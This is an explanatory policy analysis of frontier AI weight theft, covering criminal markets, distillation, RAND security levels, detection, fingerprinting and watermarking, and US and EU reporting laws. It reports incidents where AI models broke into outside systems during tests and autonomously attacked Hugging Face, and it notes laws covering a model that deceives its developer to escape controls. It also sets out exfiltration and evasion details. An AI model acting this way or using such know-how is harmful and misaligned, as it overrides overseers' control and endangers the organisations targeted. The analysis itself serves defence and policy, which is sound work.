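Banerjee's point that the developer could undercut a thief's public service doesn't hold while the model is unreleased, because customers couldn't get it anywhere else. Banerjee expects the company to respond by releasing the model and winning them back, but concedes in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy could slow the release. Safety testing could also slow it, and a company that had restricted a model because of its hacking ability might be unwilling to release it at all.

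Criminals might also pay for a service with no refusals and no monitoring by the developer. Hosting many users at once costs little per person, so the thief could keep the price low. However, the thief would have to find these customers without attracting police attention. Free models also increasingly provide the same thing, so customers would have reason to pay only for abilities that those models still lacked.

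If such a service answered enough requests, a customer could distill the model and start a competing service, which could stay online after the police found the first one.

### What criminals use now

The market for a stolen model depends on what criminals can already get. They already use closed models through ordinary accounts, as Uren's hacker did, or through stolen credentials. Coruna's Chinese users may also have used a language model. Google noticed that some comments in their software contained emojis and looked like a model had written them, but it couldn't say which model.

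The same people can download open-weight models with the refusals already removed, and these are good enough for fraud and simple malware. There is less public evidence of serious attacks with such models, as Lambert noted of GLM-5.3, but their use in a crime is hard to prove because a model run on a private machine leaves no records with a provider.

Ease of use may explain why criminals go to some trouble to get access to hosted models. The intruders at Fireworks AI got into customer accounts at a company that runs open-weight models, which they could have downloaded for free. They may have wanted data, but people who resell this kind of access sell computing power and convenience as well as a model. A stolen frontier model would be more capable than a hosted open-weight model but much less convenient for criminals to use.

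### Publishing the weights

Banerjee thinks a thief who believed strongly in open-source software might publish the weights, but states probably wouldn't. A state that published them would lose its head start the same day, and the developer might recognize its model. Banerjee also doubts that activists could break into a leading AI company unless attackers gained a very large advantage over defenders, in which case governments would be the greater worry.

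This argument applies to outsiders who break in, but both public model leaks came from people who didn't need to. An employee with a grievance or a cause could publish a model without an intelligence agency's skills. Publication can also follow a failed sale. Symantec recounts that the Shadow Brokers first released samples and offered the rest to the highest bidder, and published their largest cache of NSA tools only about eight months later. A criminal who had stolen weights might likewise demand money from the developer and publish them if the developer refused.

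Publication is probably the least likely outcome if a state steals the weights, and one of the more likely outcomes if an insider leaks them. It would also reach the most people. Cloud companies could host the model for customers, as they do with open-weight models, unless governments or the developer's lawyers stopped them. Companies abroad might ignore those lawyers, and engineers everywhere could work on compressing the model to fit on cheaper machines, which took days with LLaMA.

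### Copying a model through its answers

A rival company can also get some of a frontier model's ability by distillation, which the Stanford researchers used on a small scale with LLaMA. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned about distillation campaigns and named six Chinese companies.

Distillation makes theft less attractive to such companies. It requires only accounts, which are much easier to replace than a route into a secure network, and it produces a model that fits their own software and chips. But distillation copies a model incompletely. The gaps are largest for skills that a model refuses to show and for unreleased models, so a thief has the most to gain from the weights in those cases.

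Someone with the weights can also distill the model more effectively. A provider usually returns only the finished text, while the weights give the probability of every possible next token. Training a second model on these probabilities gives it much more information about what the first has learned.

Theft and distillation give a model's abilities to different people. A state that steals weights has reason to hide them, but several Chinese developers publish their models, so an ability that one of them acquires by distillation can soon be on anyone's computer. A government could also combine the two by letting a domestic company distill a stolen model into a smaller one and publish that as the company's own work. The original developer might suspect the theft, but the company could have produced a similar model from answers collected through an ordinary customer account. The public would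 then have part of the stolen model's ability, while the government would still have the only stolen copy.

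## What can defenders do before and after each kind of leak?

Defenders of a frontier model's weights have to do most of their work before a theft. The weights are easier to guard than an exploit, because the file is enormous and only a few computers need to hold it. But once the file is stolen, the developer is in a worse position than the owner of a leaked exploit, because the developer may not notice the theft and has no patch to send to the people at risk.

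### Guarding a small file and a large one

Many people handle an exploit in normal use. Programmers write it, a broker may sell it, an agency's operators load it onto their servers, and each attack sends at least part of it to the target, who may capture it. An exploit is also small enough for an insider like Peter Williams to take on a portable drive.

Defenders can keep weights in only a few places. RAND points out that most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file. Researchers and customers can send requests through software that returns answers but offers no way to copy the weights. This doesn't protect the weights when another organization runs the model on its own machines, as an early Mistral customer did before one of the customer's employees leaked Miqu.

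A model's large file size also helps defenders, because sending W bytes at R bits per second takes 8W/R seconds. The table compares a one-megabyte exploit with an 8-terabyte model, the size implied by Lambert's rough estimate for Mythos Preview.

| File | At 10 gigabits per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit (1 megabyte) | under a thousandth of a second | 0.8 seconds |
| Model (8 terabytes) | 1 hour 47 minutes | 74 days |

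A developer could limit all traffic leaving the servers that hold the weights to the slower rate. Customers would still get their answers, because text takes up little bandwidth. Ten megabits per second is enough for more than 250,000 tokens of plain text per second, or over 12,000 people receiving 20 tokens per second each. A large provider would need a higher limit, or many clusters with a limit on each. None of these limits would hinder someone stealing an exploit.

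A slow transfer also gives defenders time to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, assume that defenders have the same chance, p, of catching the thief on any given day. Under that assumption, the thief completes a transfer lasting D days with probability (1 − p)^D. If p is 2 percent, a thief who needs 74 days has about a 22 percent chance of finishing, while one who needs less than two hours is almost certain to finish. Interrupting the transfer is worthwhile even near the end, since an incomplete set of weights is worth far less than a complete one. Brown and colleagues also found that compression can make weights much quicker to steal, which weakens this protection.

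Attackers can steal even very large files when nobody limits or watches outgoing data. Hackers allegedly took about four terabytes from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Limits on network traffic also don't stop an insider from carrying data out on a hard drive, so developers have to control which people and devices get near the servers.

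A developer's methods can leak even if it protects its weights well. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the techniques and design knowledge behind AI progress. These are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. An employee can reveal a technique in conversation, which makes techniques more like exploits than weights in this respect. A rival who obtains them still has to pay for training, but may be able to build a similar model more cheaply.

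### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study is the most detailed public account of what protecting weights would take. It lists 38 methods of attack in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribery, planted job candidates, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. RAND asked experts how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They judged eight to be out of reach for the three weaker classes but probably feasible for the two stronger ones.

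RAND then defined five security levels by the strongest class of attacker that each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, low-priority attacks by skilled groups |
| 3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Well-known hacking gangs, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
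| 4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Rare state operations with very large resources |

At level 2, the developer keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers and encrypts them whenever they move. It doesn't try to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest remaining risks at this level. Level 3 gives fewer people access, requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions, and assumes that an attacker may already be inside. Level 4 isolates the storage and bans other devices nearby. It also builds the limit on outgoing data into the hardware, so an intruder can't remove it by changing a software setting.

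No leading developer appears to have published a 2026 rating of its own security on this scale, and the indirect evidence isn't very informative. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the lower-level measures for protecting know-how, which largely match good industry practice. That is a guess, and these measures would not stop an intelligence agency. For know-how, they think levels 4 and 5 would disrupt daily work and might require government help.

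Recent incidents also suggest that level 3 is hard to reach, because it requires suppliers to be as secure as the developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges "a failure of operational security" after the company's models broke into outside computer systems during hacking tests. An outside company's test environment had mistakenly given the models internet access. Nobody stole weights in these incidents, but they show how a supplier's mistake can defeat a precaution the developer thought was in place.

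A self-rating would also be of little use without outside checking. RAND's scores estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, but a valuable model may attract many operations. If 20 independent operations each had a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

### Noticing the theft

Attackers who use an exploit risk having it captured, as happened with Coruna and Operation Triangulation. Researchers who capture an exploit can identify and report the flaw it uses, even if they never learn who wrote the code. An owner who missed the theft may therefore discover it when someone else attacks with the stolen exploit.

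A developer has the best chance of detecting the theft of a model while the thief is still copying the file. RAND's measures for this include logs of every sensitive action, automatic alerts for unusual behavior, and honeypots, which are decoys that no honest employee has a reason to touch. Still, finding no sign of theft doesn't mean that none has occurred. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone finds them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

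Once the thief has the weights, defenders can see only the effects of using them, and those effects may reveal little. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). This was a test that went wrong, not a theft, and OpenAI had good reason to come forward. A thief wouldn't come forward, so the victim might never find out which model had attacked it.

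Even a developer with full records can take a long time to find out what its model has done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had entered real systems during tests. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it discovered that this search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. The developer of a stolen model couldn't do such a search, because it would have no transcripts of what the copy did.

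### Recognizing a stolen model

A developer has a better chance if the thief sells access or publishes the file, because it can then test the suspicious model.

One method, called fingerprinting, compares two models' answers. The developer gives both models hundreds of prompts that have many acceptable answers, such as a request to name an imaginary village. Each model tends to give some answers more often than others. If the two models' most frequent answers match far more often than those of unrelated models, they probably have a common origin. This works even if the developer made no preparations before the theft. However, a model distilled from the original may give many of the same answers, so a match doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights.

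A hidden trigger gives stronger evidence but has to be in the model before the theft. During training, the developer teaches the model to answer a long, meaningless phrase, which ordinary users would never type by chance, with a particular sentence. If an unrelated model has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the expected answer to each of three such phrases, and the chances are independent, it has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of passing all three tests. A distilled model would probably fail, because the answers it learned from are unlikely to include the secret phrases.

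A developer can also watermark the weights themselves with a faint pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. Brown and colleagues found this the most promising of the three defenses they studied because it required few resources and was reasonably hard to remove. The watermark is most useful when investigators have the file, for instance after seizing a server. If the developer marks each copy differently, investigators may also be able to tell which one leaked.

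A thief can make these tests harder by altering the model or filtering the requests that reach it, and the tests are useless if the thief never gives outsiders access to it. A positive result shows whose model it is, which could be vital in court, but it doesn't show who took the file or disable any copy. Mistral soon recognized Miqu as its own, but people who had downloaded it could still use it.

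### When the owner can still switch the model off

The unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 shows what a developer can do when it still controls the weights. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access two weeks earlier, on the day Anthropic announced the model.

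One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. According to Tom's Hardware, the group had learned the naming pattern from data stolen from Mercor, whose attackers got in through a compromised open-source tool. Mistakes at companies several steps away from Anthropic therefore exposed its systems.

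The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The users could query the model but did not have its weights. They reportedly kept to harmless tasks, such as making websites, because they feared that Anthropic would notice them and cut off their access. Anthropic's ability to do so seems to have limited what they did with the model even before Anthropic knew about them.

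That control works only if somebody uses it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group still had access on April 23. David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and that this made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached the model. That claim is speculation, and it concerns access to the model rather than to its weights, which far fewer people can reach.

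A stronger example of a developer shutting off access to its models came in June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. If someone had already copied the weights, they could have kept using the model after every customer lost access.

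### What a developer can do after a theft

After an exploit leaks, its owner can warn the software's maker, as the NSA warned Microsoft about EternalBlue. The owner of a stolen model can only make particular uses of it harder. RAND calls planning for the aftermath of a theft important but doesn't cover it in its study, which is about prevention.

The developer should first find out how the thief got in and whether the thief is still there. This won't recover the lost model, but it may stop the thief from taking the next one and renewing the head start.

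Next, the developer can help likely targets defend themselves. If it had restricted the model to a few partners because of its hacking ability, the theft weakens the case for that restriction. Keeping the model from a hospital's software supplier no longer protects the hospital from the thief, and it prevents the supplier from using the model to look for the flaws the thief could find. With wider access, some customers would try to misuse the model, but the developer could still monitor them and close their accounts.

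Which targets to help first depends on who has the weights. A foreign intelligence agency would probably go after government networks and defense companies, while criminals would look for anyone who can pay. Defenses outside computing may also need strengthening. If the model is strong in biology, for example, suppliers of synthetic DNA could check orders more strictly for a while. The thief can use the model while these measures are being put in place, but they also protect against the free models that will arrive later.

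Governments can try to keep the thief from getting enough computing power. Controls built around large training clusters may miss the much smaller cluster needed to run a stolen model, as the American rule on remote access shows. A tip about a particular customer or data center will probably help more than a general restriction.

Lawyers can demand that websites remove a published copy and that cloud companies stop hosting the model, which would at least keep it off large, convenient services. Criminal charges may deter insiders, who usually live where the police can arrest them. Peter Williams received 87 months in prison, but by then the exploits had gone to a Russian broker.

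Deterring a state is harder. Its hackers are unlikely to face trial, so the threat has to be sanctions, expulsions or retaliation. These can work only if the victim notices the theft and can identify the culprit with enough confidence to act. A government that expects to remain undetected has little to fear from them, so better monitoring at the developer may do more for deterrence than harsher penalties.

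### Who should hear about a theft

People who discover a software flaw usually have a good reason to keep it quiet at first, because announcing it before a patch exists tells other attackers where to look. This argument is much weaker for stolen weights, because news of the theft doesn't give anyone else the file. The developer has no patch to wait for, but it may still want a short delay if an intruder is inside its network or the police are following a suspect.

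A developer should tell its government as soon as it has good evidence of a theft, even if it doesn't yet know the details. Officials would need to know which model the thief took, when, what the model can do, whether it was a version without refusals, and whether the thief also got the software needed to run it. The developer could share its hidden triggers in confidence, so that investigators could test suspicious services without alerting the thief.

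The public needs less detail but should hear about the theft soon afterward. Companies that run hospitals or power grids can't prepare for a threat they don't know about. Microsoft released the EternalBlue patch quietly, for example, and many administrators had not installed it when WannaCry arrived. A public notice should name the kinds of attack that have become more likely and tell people what to do about them. It should leave out the triggers and any route into the AI company that is still open.

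### What the law requires

Current law requires much less. The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a developer must report a theft of weights | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it is a serious cybersecurity breach |
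| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 5 days |
| Shorter deadline | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

SB 53 counts the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, reproduced by the AI law archive AGORA). A company that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under that clause. If someone did get hurt later, it might be impossible to connect the injury to the theft, because the developer would have no records of how the stolen copy was used.

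Other parts of the definition cover some of the remaining cases. A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes certain incidents that cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. Read literally, the law could require a report when a model gets out of the company by deceiving its developer, but not when a human spy steals it.

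The first version of New York's rule was broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that it covered any theft of weights that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The theft of a model with dangerous hacking or biology skills could therefore have qualified before anyone was injured. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adopts California's condition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

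The European deadlines summarized in BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* come closest to covering a quiet theft. Copying a frontier model's weights would almost certainly count as a serious breach, even if it hurt no one. Developers don't have to sign the code and can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

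Both state laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, though developers can redact sensitive details. The European code is more specific: according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, developers must specify which attackers their defenses are meant to stop, including insiders, and run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased weights. A developer could meet these requirements without mentioning RAND's levels, but naming the attackers would let outsiders make a rough comparison with those levels.

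All three deadlines are for reports to government offices, not to the public, and California and New York exempt the reports they receive from public records laws. California will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027, and New York from 2028. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report early. So may the European code's statement, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. But a hospital can't act on an anonymized summary published months after the theft.

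Whether the public hears sooner therefore depends largely on the developer. Anthropic published an account of break-ins by its models and notified the affected organizations, and OpenAI acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face. In those cases, the outside victims knew or could have found out. If a company's weights are stolen, it and the thief may be the only ones who know, and the company would have to announce an embarrassing failure that nobody else had noticed.
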